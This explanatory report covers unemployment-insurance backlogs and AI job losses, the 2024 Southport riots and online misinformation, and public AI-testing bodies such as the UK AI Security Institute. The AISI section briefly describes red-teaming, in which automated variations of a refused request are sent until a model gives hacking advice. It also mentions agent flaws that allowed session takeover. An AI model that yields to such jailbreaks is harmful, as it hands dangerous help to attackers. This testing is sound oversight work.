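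Stricter checks on everyone would have delayed honest claimants further, but a computer can run some checks in seconds. The inspector general found $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments linked to four warning signs, such as a Social Security number that was used in several states or belonged to a dead person. States could have held back claims with these signs and paid the rest.

In 2021 Congress provided $2 billion to improve unemployment insurance systems, then took back half of it in 2023. Funding to prepare for emergencies is easy to cut once claims are low.

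### Why a queue outlasts the surge

Suppose an office can handle 10,000 claims a week and receives 60,000 a week for four weeks. It receives 240,000, handles 40,000 and has 200,000 waiting. If new claims then fall to 5,000 a week, the queue shrinks by only 5,000 a week, so clearing it takes 40 weeks. In general, a queue of *B* claims takes

*B* / (*c* − *a*)

weeks to clear, if *c* is the number the office can handle each week and *a* is the number that arrive.

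| Invented case | Waiting after four weeks | Further weeks to clear |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 handled throughout | 200,000 | 40 |
| Capacity doubles after the surge | 200,000 | 13 |
| Capacity doubles at the start | 160,000 | 11 |
| Software safely pays half the claims without staff | 80,000 | 11 |
| As in the first case, but new claims fall only to 9,000 | 200,000 | 200 |

If the office takes claims in order, a person who applies at the end of the fourth week waits 20 weeks in the first case. At $400 a week, she is owed $8,000 by then and may already have been evicted. The last case is the most worrying for AI, because an office that normally runs close to its limit can hardly ever clear a backlog.

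Sending every claimant a provisional payment while their claim is pending would protect them better than any increase in staff. Some would turn out not to qualify, and recovering money they had already spent would be difficult and sometimes cruel. An unemployment office could limit the loss by making provisional payments only to claimants whose tax records already show a recent job.

### How job losses from AI might differ

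Employers would probably adopt AI over months or years, whereas the pandemic closed restaurants within days. A slower rise in claims would give benefit offices time to hire. If claims at the invented office rose from 10,000 to 12,000 a week, its queue would grow by 2,000 a week and take 100 weeks to reach the same 200,000. If the office noticed the rise and trained enough extra staff within six months, the queue would stop growing at 52,000.

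The losses could also last longer. Most restaurants reopened, but a company that has replaced its translators with software may never hire translators again. Most states pay benefits for at most 26 weeks, which may be too short for someone who has to change occupation. Many experienced workers never earn as much again after a layoff. In a study of Pennsylvania in the 1980s, long-serving workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs still earned about 25% less six years later than they otherwise would have.

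Job losses would be concentrated in certain occupations, and probably in the places where many people work in them. If an occupation employs 2% of the workforce and a quarter of its workers lose their jobs, national unemployment rises by at most half a percentage point. In a town where a call centre is the largest employer, unemployment could double. All this assumes that workers are dismissed, but the best current evidence suggests that employers are hiring fewer beginners, and most of the usual remedies don't reach them.

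### Longer benefits and automatic payments

People do take longer to find work when benefits last longer, as critics say, but the effect seems modest. Germany used to give 18 months of benefits to workers who lost their jobs after turning 42, and 12 months to those who were slightly younger. Researchers who compared workers on either side of that cutoff found that each extra month of benefits added about three days to their time out of work.

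The American evidence is more disputed. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress extended benefits to up to 99 weeks. By one estimate, this raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points in early 2011. Other economists concluded that ending the extensions in late 2013 created 1.8 million jobs the next year. A later study looked at states that got longer benefits because of errors in the unemployment figures, and found that the extensions raised unemployment by at most 0.3 points. That design is more convincing because the errors were unrelated to how easy it was to find a job.

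In summer 2021 about half the states ended the pandemic benefits early. A study of bank records compared people in those states with people elsewhere, all of whom had been receiving benefits that spring. Ending benefits early raised employment among recipients by 4.4 percentage points. But they earned only about five cents more for each dollar of benefits they lost, and most had less money as a result.

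Extending benefits by 13 weeks at $400 a week costs $5,200 per person, or $5.2 billion if a million people use all 13 weeks. The extension gives recipients more time to look for work or retrain, but it doesn't help anyone who never qualified for benefits.

Congress could also make extra payments start automatically when unemployment passes a set level. The $600 payments ended in July 2020, when the statute set them to expire, although unemployment was still about 10%. Congress did not agree on a smaller supplement until December. A trigger would have kept the payments going and reduced them as people found work. But spending could grow by tens of billions of dollars without a vote, though a cap on the total would limit this.

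The United States already has such a trigger for extra weeks of benefits, but it was designed for sudden recessions. In one version, a state's unemployment rate must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in the same period of either of the two previous years. If AI pushed a state's rate to 7% and the rate stayed there, the state would no longer meet the second condition after two years, and the extra weeks would stop even though it would be no easier for unemployed people to find work.

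A slow rise in unemployment could also fail to trigger payments. Many proposals would start them when the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. If AI added half a point evenly over three years, the rate would never be more than about 0.2 points above that low. A trigger for AI job losses would need to cover a longer period and use data on individual states and occupations. Employers and workers might then change how they describe a job so that it qualifies.

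### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. A US programme for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years. To qualify, workers had to earn less than $50,000 a year in the new job. A supervisor whose salary fell from $48,000 to $36,000 would have received half the $12,000 difference, or $6,000 a year, until she reached the $10,000 limit.

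Economists compared workers just above the age limit with those just below it. Eligible workers were roughly 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed in the first two years after losing their jobs, and they earned about a quarter more over four years, mostly because they found work sooner. The economists estimated that the programme roughly paid for itself through higher taxes and lower benefits. But it was open only to a small group, and Congress let the wider trade programme lapse for new applicants in 2022.

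A Canadian trial in the 1990s was less encouraging. The government offered some displaced workers, chosen at random, 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised the share who found one in time by about 4 percentage points and had little effect on how many people were working later. Much of the money went to people who would have taken the same job anyway.

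Wage insurance might therefore suit experienced workers who hold out too long for their old salary. It is less useful if there are few jobs of any kind nearby, and it can't help a 22-year-old who has no previous wage to insure.

### Retraining

The evidence on retraining is mixed, so a government should check the evidence for the specific programme it plans to fund. In a large American trial that began in 2011, 28 local areas offered randomly chosen jobseekers funded training as well as advice. After 30 months, the offer of training had not clearly raised earnings, although one-to-one help with finding a job had.

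Studies of retraining for workers displaced by trade disagree. An official evaluation in 2012 matched participants with similar unemployed people and found that, four years later, participants earned about $3,300 a year less. A later study made use of differences in how readily government investigators approved applications. Workers whose application happened to reach a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. The later method better accounts for the possibility that people with poor prospects are more likely to seek retraining.

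Some programmes that train people for particular employers do much better. In several randomised trials, they raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. One of them, Year Up, trains people aged 18 to 24 for about six months, then places them with a company for another six. It raised their earnings by about $7,000 a year or more for several years and cost roughly $28,000 per person.

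Such programmes usually select applicants carefully, so the results might not hold for everyone who loses a job. The results also depend on the occupation staying in demand, and Year Up has trained many of its students for IT support and customer service. An economist at Germany's Ifo Institute, quoted by Dow Jones Newswires, says AI can already largely take over some entry-level work, including IT support and office assistance. Paying training providers partly according to graduates' earnings two years later would make them more careful about what they teach, though it could also tempt them to reject the applicants who need most help.

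### Shorter hours with part pay

If a company has a fifth less work, it can dismiss 20 of its 100 employees or cut everyone's hours by a fifth. Germany encourages the second choice by paying most employees 60% of the net wages they lose. Someone who normally takes home €1,000 a week would get €800 from the employer and €120 from the state. About 6 million Germans were on this scheme in April 2020. A little over half of American states offer something similar, but few employers use it.

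Research on Switzerland's scheme found that it prevented dismissals and that lower spending on unemployment benefits offset much of its cost. In Italy, companies that used the scheme after 2008 cut hours by about 40% and kept about 45% more staff than they otherwise would have, but the difference in staffing disappeared once the payments stopped. The Italian scheme also kept workers at weak companies when stronger ones could have hired them.

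The main objection to using the scheme for AI is that it works best when the work is coming back, and tasks taken over by software usually don't return to people. Part pay for six months could still help if employees used the free days to train for other work in the same company. Without an end date, the government would be paying for jobs that no longer exist.

### Naming AI in layoff notices

Since 1988, US law has generally required companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure. Research in Sweden suggests that longer notice helps people find their next job sooner and at better pay, because they start looking while they still have a salary. But the employer has to keep paying staff it no longer needs, some of whom will work less hard.

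Since March 2025, New York has also asked companies on its layoff notice form whether automation was a reason for the job cuts. In the first few months, none of the employers that filed notices ticked the box. Either AI had played no part or they did not want to admit it. Companies can exaggerate AI's role too, since investors may prefer hearing about AI to hearing about falling sales. According to Marketplace, Procter & Gamble and Allstate alluded to AI when they announced large job cuts in November 2026 but did not necessarily give it as the cause.

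A federal bill of November 2025 would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. A company that merges two departments, buys new software and loses a customer in the same year could honestly attribute its layoffs to any of the three, so officials would struggle to prove a report false. Officials could more easily ask how many employees were dismissed, which tasks they did, and whether the company had bought software for those tasks.

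Even perfect notices would miss the young people companies never hired. American employers already report each worker's wages to their state every quarter, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. If they did, officials could track how many beginners are hired in each occupation without asking employers to explain the changes. Small firms would have extra paperwork. The figures would arrive a few months late, but that is soon enough to track a decline that has taken years.

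## False information and public disorder: the English riots of 2024

Job losses and poverty can contribute to unrest over years, but a riot can also start within a day of a single crime. On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls, Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar, at a dance class in Southport in north-west England. People online gave him a false name and falsely claimed he was a Muslim asylum seeker. Over the following days, crowds in many English towns attacked mosques, police officers and hotels housing asylum seekers.

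False posts certainly reached a great many people, and they probably helped turn anger into violence, though other causes mattered too. AI systems that recommend posts probably helped the false story spread, but nobody has measured by how much, and there is little sign that AI-generated text or images made much difference. The common account that AI spread lies and the lies caused the riots combines claims about the posts' reach, their effect and AI's role, which need separate evidence.

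### From a false name to a riot

The false name was circulating by late afternoon on the day of the murders. At 5:51 pm a website called Channel3 Now posted it on X, claiming that the suspect had arrived by small boat in 2023 and was known to the security service. The post had nearly two million views before it came down, according to *An inspection of the police response to the public disorder* by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS.

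Merseyside Police told the public that evening that the suspect was 17, lived in Lancashire and came from Cardiff. At 8:05 pm it specified that he was born in Cardiff. The next day it said the name shared online was wrong, but by 3 pm that day about 18,000 X accounts had mentioned the name more than 30,000 times.

That evening about 1,000 people attended a vigil in Southport. Online messages had named ten places and three dates for people to gather, so the police could not easily tell which to take seriously. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the force's chief constable, Serena Kennedy, said that about 70 people who had not come to mourn then walked to the local mosque. They arrived at 7:40 pm and turned violent within seven minutes. Officers formed a line around the building, which had people inside.

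| Date in 2024 | What the public learned | Disorder and response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | False name; police say the suspect was born in Cardiff | None yet |
| 30 July | Police say the name is false | Crowd attacks the Southport mosque |
| 31 July | Police announce the charges around midnight | Disorder in London, Manchester and elsewhere |
| 1 August | A judge lets the media name the suspect | The prime minister meets police leaders |
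| 2 to 5 August | | The most widespread rioting, including attacks on hotels |
| 7 August | First prison sentences | National police mobilisation under way; large counter-protests |
| 10 August | | 6,675 public order officers on duty, the peak |

The police had rated the national threat of disorder as low, despite several serious outbreaks since 2021. Rowe's *Midsummer riots report* says that the police decided on national mobilisation by 5 August, and that police leaders later admitted they should have done so on 2 August. GB News' *'No evidence of two-tier policing' in summer riots, official report says* reports a total of 246 protests, counter-protests and incidents of disorder, 88 of them significant.

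Nobody can say exactly what ended the riots, because extra police, prison sentences and counter-protests all came at about the same time. HMICFRS thinks quick convictions and long sentences deterred people, but it did not formally study why the disorder stopped.

### How far the false posts reached

*Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), the report of an inquiry by Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, cites an estimate that false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen, so one person scrolling all evening can account for dozens. Many of the people who saw the posts lived abroad or did not believe them.

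Some of the other figures are much less reliable. The committee gives the false name a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people, which is the sum of the followers of every account that mentioned it. That sum counts many people more than once, and most followers miss most posts. The committee also says the name was seen 420,000 times, which cannot be right if a single post containing it had nearly two million views. The figure may be a count of mentions.

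Even without these totals, there is good evidence that false information reached many people. In another case, LinkedIn removed a post blaming a "migrant" after a few hundred people had seen it, but others had already copied it to other sites. The removal didn't affect those copies, which had more than two million views within hours.

### Why people rioted

The choice of target is the best evidence that the false story influenced the violence. A crowd attacked a mosque one day after strangers had called the killer a Muslim, and the police had said nothing that pointed to Islam. HMICFRS concluded that online posts were "a main cause" of the seriousness and escalation of the disorder. It counted true and false posts together, since a video of a real riot can also bring people onto the streets.

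But the worst rioting came after the media published the suspect's real name and the police said he was born in Cardiff. Some rioters may not have heard or believed this, and others probably had different reasons to be there. HMICFRS also blamed poverty, immigration policy and distrust of the police, and found no convincing evidence that any group had planned the disorder. Most offenders lived nearby. The Children's Commissioner for England interviewed children who had taken part, and many described a sudden decision driven by curiosity, excitement or a grudge against the police. She found that their accounts did not support blaming misinformation.

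Only 147 of the 1,804 people arrested by January 2025 were children, and the adults may have had different motives. Many police forces did not interview suspects about why they had joined in, and no agency had analysed the offenders as a group when HMICFRS reported. A list of what each person had read in the days before the riot, and when, would have been better evidence than impressions.

### What AI contributed

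Social media companies use machine learning, a form of AI, to decide which posts to show. A recommendation system estimates how likely each user is to reply to a post, share it or keep watching, and shows them more of the posts they are likely to respond to in these ways. An angry reply still counts as a reply, so people who argued against the false name could have helped to spread it.

X listed the name among its trending topics, and TikTok suggested it as a search. TikTok says it removed the suggestion the same evening. This shows that automated systems directed people to the name, but not how many would have found it anyway. To find out, researchers would need the companies' records or a comparison with users who saw posts in chronological order. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said there was overwhelming evidence that recommendation systems helped to drive the unrest,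 but it also asked for research into how far they spread harm.

The committee heard that companies had a financial reason to leave popular posts up. One campaign group estimated that the accounts of certain right-wing figures could have earned X about £28,000 a day in advertising. That is a small amount for a company of X's size, and X, Meta and TikTok denied profiting from the unrest. The more plausible concern is that a system built to hold people's attention will promote rumours during a crisis.

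The evidence on generative AI, which produces new text and images, is thinner. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on posts, found that Meta had wrongly left up two hateful images of Muslims that were probably AI-generated. One showed Muslim men chasing a small child. An analyst also suspected that Channel3 Now used AI to gather material from social media and the press, because the site had combined genuine police statements with the false name, though a careless human writer could have done the same. HMICFRS did not list generative AI among the main causes.

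Anyone could have typed the false name in a few seconds. Witnesses told the committee that a system for producing endless variations of a false message could cost as little as $400, but the 2024 riots were not limited by a shortage of false messages. A realistic fake video of a second attack, or of a police officer confirming the rumour, could do more harm than a written message, because the police would have to disprove something people thought they had seen.

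### What the police could say

Once the police have arrested a suspect, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 forbids anyone to publish material that creates a substantial risk of seriously prejudicing the trial. The suspect's age also gave him protection against being named. The police could have caused the trial to collapse by saying too much. But MPs found that the restrictions had left an information vacuum, according to Police Professional's *Quick fixes not enough to address policing lessons of summer 2024 disorder*.

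On the evening of 31 July, Kennedy wanted to state the suspect's religion because nothing at that time suggested he was Muslim and attacks on Muslims were increasing. Her staff sent a draft to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) at about 9:30 pm. A local prosecutor came to police headquarters and spent 90 minutes opposing the plan, and Kennedy removed the reference to religion. At 11:30 pm the national CPS press office emailed to say it had no objection, but the officers were preparing for the press conference and did not see the message.

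This delay arose largely because two offices of the same organisation gave different answers about guidelines that were 19 years old. It had little to do with the speed of social media. Kennedy would not claim that an earlier statement would have stopped the disorder.

Reassuring the public quickly can also backfire. In October 2024 prosecutors charged the killer with further offences, including possessing an al-Qaeda training manual, and critics accused the authorities of hiding it. If police statements in July had gone beyond his religion and ruled out any interest in Islamist violence, the police would have had to correct them at a very damaging time.

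Merseyside Police faced a similar situation in May 2025, when a driver hit people celebrating Liverpool's football title. Within hours, the force announced that it had arrested a white British man. Researchers at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security found that the fast, coordinated response helped to limit false claims, according to LiFO's *Βρετανία: Επιβάλλει «πρωτόκολλα κρίσης» στις εφαρμογές social media*. This is weak evidence because it is a single case, and especially because the truth happened to contradict the likely rumour.

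Since August 2025, national guidance has encouraged police forces to consider releasing the ethnicity and nationality of people charged in high-profile cases. This should help counter rumours like the one in Southport. However, if the police always announce that a suspect is British when he is, people will soon take silence to mean that he isn't. Releasing these details in all serious cases would avoid this problem, but it would draw attention to ethnicity in crimes where it is irrelevant.

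Some police forces did well with ordinary methods. Essex Police put press officers, intelligence staff and hate crime investigators in one room, where they identified up to 35 supposed protests as false. When people circulated an address in Nottinghamshire as the site of an immigration protest, officers broadcast live from outside and explained that a vulnerable older person lived there. Essex Police believes its work helped prevent serious disorder, but nobody has tested that.

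After the 2011 riots, HMICFRS recommended a national centre to watch for signs of disorder. By 2024 the police had one, but it was too small for the job. Some forces that found illegal posts that year saved them as evidence but never asked the platforms to take them down.

### Fast trials and long sentences

By 22 January 2025 the police had brought 1,071 charges. There were also 101 prosecutions for online offences, mostly under older laws such as the ban on stirring up racial hatred. Only three people had been convicted under the Online Safety Act's new offences of sending false or threatening messages. The police arrested one X user over the false claims about the killer, but prosecutors lacked the evidence to bring a charge because they had to prove the user knew the message was false.

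A Merseyside man who ran a Telegram channel called Southport Wake Up received seven and a half years for several offences. The most disputed sentence was given to Lucy Connolly, a childminder. On the evening of the murders, she posted on X calling for mass deportation and telling people to set fire to hotels full of asylum seekers for all she cared. She deleted the post after a few hours. A judge sentenced her to 31 months for intending to stir up racial hatred, only five months less than another court gave a rioter who had punched a police officer.

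Her supporters said that a rash post by someone with no criminal record did not deserve prison. Against that, she pleaded guilty to an offence that requires intent, hundreds of thousands of people saw the post, and rioters later tried to burn hotels. The Court of Appeal upheld the sentence in May 2025. A call to burn a hotel is not protected opinion, but research on deterrence generally finds that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence. Courts could therefore have kept much of the deterrent effect with fast trials and shorter terms.

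The BBC's *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots* reports that the Home Affairs Committee found no evidence for claims that the police had treated the rioters more harshly than other groups. The fast trials delayed other people's cases. A senior officer in one force told HMICFRS that 180 Crown Court cases had been postponed, some by about a year. Another force paused work on a murder investigation.

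### What the Online Safety Act left out

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but Ofcom, the communications regulator, could not enforce the Act's duties on illegal content until 17 March 2025. During the riots it could do little more than write to the platforms, which it did publicly on 7 August 2024.

The Act requires platforms to assess risks and to remove illegal posts swiftly once they know about them, but it sets no specific deadline. Ofcom can fine a company that fails to do this, but it can't take down a post itself. Calls to attack a mosque were already illegal, but a false claim that a murderer is an asylum seeker usually isn't, so platforms would have had no duty to remove it. The previous government had dropped rules on material that is legal but harmful to adults. HMICFRS noticed another gap in the Act, which doesn't list encouraging a riot as a priority offence.

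The minister responsible, Baroness Jones, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Act would have made a "material" difference by letting Ofcom insist on the removal of illegal posts. The committee disagreed, and representatives of Meta, TikTok and X could not say how the Act would have changed what they did. The two views are partly about different posts, since the minister was talking about incitement and the committee about falsehoods. HMICFRS noted that a post of either kind can do its damage within minutes, while enforcement takes months.

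MPs wanted platforms to show a post to fewer people, rather than delete it, once fact-checkers had found it false. This would restrict speech less than removal, but after the Southport attack it would have started late. On the first evening, nobody outside the investigation could be sure that the suspect's name circulating online was wrong, so fact-checkers would have had to wait for the police.

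The committee also wanted a new law on generative AI, because the Act covers chatbots only if they have certain features, such as letting users share content or searching websites. MPs renewed their calls for reform in May 2026, but the government resisted, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026).

### Ofcom's crisis protocol

Ofcom began work on emergency measures on 23 October 2024, according to its *Crisis response protocol criteria and internal assessment methodology*. It consulted the public from June 2025 and announced its decision on 9 June 2026. The measures took effect on 2 November 2026, according to da Costa's *Big Tech Must Now Deploy Emergency Response Teams*. That was 27 months after the murders, even though Ofcom had sped up this part of its plans.

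The measures apply to platforms with at least 7 million monthly UK users and a medium risk of carrying the relevant content, and to high-risk platforms of any size. Mondaq's *Services Caught By The OSA Need A Crisis Response Protocol, Says Ofcom* describes what such a platform should do:

- choose warning signs of a crisis and monitor them;
- name a response team that includes senior staff;
- write down how it will deal with a surge of illegal content, or of content harmful to children;
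- record afterwards what worked and what did not.

Large platforms should also give the police a dedicated way to reach them. Meta told HMICFRS that communication between the companies and the authorities had been fragmented and slow. Meta did not designate the riots a crisis under its own policy until 5 August, a week after the murders.

The protocol covers content such as hate, threats, terrorism and foreign interference, but not false claims that are legal. A platform could follow it fully and still recommend posts containing a false name to millions of people, as long as the posts didn't break the law.

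Critics worry that platforms will remove legitimate posts. A platform may act when a crisis is only likely, and it need not publish its protocol, so a witness whose video disappears might never learn why. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Ofcom accepted that moderators might make more mistakes in a crisis but considered the measures proportionate. Ofcom cannot declare a crisis or order a platform to delete a post. This limits political control, but it also leaves the decision to companies that would rather delete too much than face a fine. If each platform published its review after a crisis, including the number of posts it restored on appeal, outsiders could see how often legitimate posts are removed.

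The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which the Act created to advise Ofcom, wrote in October that overreacting to false information may be a greater threat than the information itself. It defines the problem as "deceptions and mistakes", and no regulator can stop people from making mistakes.

Ofcom has also begun to collect evidence on how platforms behave. X has submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag, according to Ofcom (2026). On 30 October the High Court upheld Ofcom's demands for information from TikTok, X and WhatsApp, da Costa writes. Ofcom could use the same powers after a future riot to find out what a recommendation system promoted.

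### AI that persuades people one at a time

AI models have become much better at changing people's minds since 2024. In a 2025 study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political questions with 19 models. Talking to a model changed opinions more than reading a short AI-written message. Training the models to persuade made them more effective but less accurate.

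In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford compared AI with skilled people. The AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate money. The donations are the more striking result because giving away money is a bigger step than changing an answer on a questionnaire. The number of extra donors still depends on the canvassers' success rate. If canvassers persuaded 2 people in 100 to give, for example, the AI would persuade almost 6.

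Someone in an experiment has agreed to a conversation and can act on it alone, but a rioter needs other people to turn up at the same place and time, and has to believe that they will. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described this with a model in which each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Suppose that in a crowd of 100, one person will start alone, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person's violence brings in the second, these two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 riot. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first person riots.

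The average opinion in the two crowds is almost the same, so a measured change in opinion is a poor guide to whether a riot will follow. Persuasion shouldn't be dismissed entirely, because in the model changing one person's mind at the right moment could matter a great deal, but a persuader would have to know who that person was. In Southport, a public post that told thousands of people the same thing at once and a visible crowd outside a mosque were much better suited to bringing rioters together than thousands of private conversations would have been.

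### Riots since 2024

*UK regulator orders social media firms to adopt measures* (Savage, 2026) reports that people rioted in Southampton in 2026 over the police response to the fatal stabbing of Henry Nowak, but does not mention any role for AI. As of early December 2026, no official inquiry was known to have found that AI had mattered in a riot in 2025 or 2026. Inquiries can take a year or more, and HMICFRS's experience suggests that they will find little unless police ask those arrested what they saw online and Ofcom gets the platforms' records before the companies delete them.

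## The UK AI Security Institute and other public bodies that must understand AI

Ofcom can demand a platform's records after a riot, and the European Commission can demand an AI developer's documents. These powers achieve little unless someone in government can interpret the material, and few governments employ people who could test a large model. Britain has built one of the largest teams that can, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Banks and security firms now rely on its tests of Mythos Preview and other models.

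### How Britain built the Institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. His government started a taskforce with £100 million and turned it into the Institute that November.

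The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In mid-2026 it listed funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the October 2026 Budget added £120 million. That is nearly twice the institute's yearly funding.

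AISI staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, and a $2 million package would be about ten times AISI's top rate for these staff. Paying 100 people that rate would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of AISI's yearly funding, so the obstacle to higher pay is probably political as much as financial. Some staff call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they will leave. If technical staff stayed two years on average, AISI would have to replace half of them every year.

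The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements with their developers. It also has research partnerships with some of these developers, and has announced that it recently expanded the one with Google DeepMind.

### What happens after a test

AISI was the only government body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview. It tested the model on simulated network attacks and published the results on 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. This gave banks and security firms evidence from a source with no commercial interest in the model. The results supported Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, which it had already made. No company is known to have cancelled a release because of an AISI test.

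AI companies change their safeguards in response to government tests. AISI's red team acts as an attacker and tries to get dangerous answers out of a model. When the model refuses, the team's software sends thousands of variations of the request until one works. The team tells the company what worked, the company tries to fix the weakness, and the team can try again. In spring 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. In 2025 AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day.

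Both sides gain when a flaw can be repaired in a day. A flaw that took six months to repair would test the arrangement much harder, because the company would have to give up those months of sales on the advice of a body that can't compel it.

AISI's findings led more directly to government action in November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned about AI companies using their models to build the next ones. They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and told a parliamentary committee about it the same day.

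The Prime Minister announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing. Although he spoke of a dangerous tipping point, he made only requests of the companies.

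The letter's evidence also came largely from the companies. A summary by Inc. Russia mentions Anthropic's figure that Claude did most of the work in 26% of its research tasks in August, up from under 1% in February. Each OpenAI researcher managed agents that did the equivalent of almost six days' work per day. AISI acknowledged that many of its figures were the developers' own estimates, and that shortages of chips or data could slow progress.

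### No power to stop a release

AISI has no regulatory power. A developer can refuse access, hand over a model too late for proper testing, or release it despite the results. The Star reports that AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained, but AISI claims privileged access to companies' development approaches. Perhaps some companies tell it more than others. Outsiders can't check, because AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

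Testing before release also misses models that a company uses only internally, as it missed those behind the Hugging Face attack. The letter warned that developers now use their strongest models for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

AISI's access to new models may also depend on the US government. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the newest models after work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Read literally, the US licence requirement of June 2026 for foreign users of Anthropic's new models also covered British government testers.

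On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would let a government block models that fail independent safety tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his other proposals, which include giving evaluators almost as much access as employees have and possibly requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Critics replied that this would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

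Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The company set the length of the delay and can end it.

If AISI could block releases, companies would challenge unfavourable results in court, so the government would need published pass marks and an appeal procedure. Companies' engineers who now discuss faults frankly with AISI might consult lawyers first. Britain could avoid some of these problems by keeping AISI as a research body and giving the power to a separate regulator that uses its results.

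### Staff, money and powers elsewhere

| Body | Staff | Budget | Access to models | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff (2026) | £66 million a year, before the extra £120 million | Voluntary agreements | None |
| EU AI Office | About 125 (2025) | €46.5 million to start with (2024) | Can demand it | Can require changes or withdrawal in the EU, and fine |
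| US CAISI | Fewer than AISI (2026) | About $10 million (2026) | Voluntary agreements | None |
| CISA | About 2,400 (end of 2025) | About $2.9 billion (2025); $2.4 billion requested for 2026 | No general right | None, but it can order federal civilian agencies to secure their systems |
| NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Not given by the NSA | Not given by the NSA | Partnerships with industry | None of its own |

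The budget figures are for different years, and CISA's money pays mostly for ordinary cybersecurity. Even so, AISI's yearly funding is about nine times CAISI's. The EU AI Office has the strongest powers, but many of its staff are lawyers and policy specialists, and some of them work on promoting AI. If each investigation of a developer needed ten specialists for a year, five investigations would occupy 50 people.

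The NSA opened its centre as the AI Security Center to bring together the agency's existing work on AI security, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. The centre looks for weaknesses in AI used by the military, the intelligence agencies and their suppliers, and works to prevent theft. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines the task as stopping AI from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The centre can draw on the agency's secret intelligence about foreign spies.

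Its place in the agency may change. *NSA se reinventează pentru războiul digital* (Grumaz, 2026) describes a plan for five large centres, one of them for AI, at an organisation with an estimated 30,000 or more employees. In September it was unclear whether the centres would replace the existing departments or be added alongside them.

### CISA's losses

CISA warns American hospitals, power companies and local governments about attacks and helps them recover. It had about 3,400 employees when President Trump took office in January 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of that year. Most of those who went took offers to resign or retire early, or left for other reasons.

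Several kinds of work stopped or shrank in 2025:

- CISA ended its election security work, including its funding for a centre that warned election offices about attacks.
- It stopped funding a similar centre for state and local governments, which then had to charge its members.
- The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. The board had been the nearest thing in cybersecurity to the air accident investigators.
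- The department also abolished the council under which companies could discuss threats with officials without the usual rules on public meetings.

The administration argued that CISA had taken on work outside its job. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, said it should focus on protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. The White House accused it of helping to censor Americans through its work on false information, and said some of its programmes duplicated state or federal ones. CISA did flag social media posts to platforms around the 2020 election, and people can reasonably object to a security agency doing that.

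But that objection applies to only a small part of the cuts. Democrats in Congress and former officials said that the agency was losing experienced people while Chinese hackers were inside American infrastructure. The way staff left supports their criticism, because resignation offers appeal most to people who can easily find another job. An agency that relies on such offers therefore doesn't choose which skills it loses.

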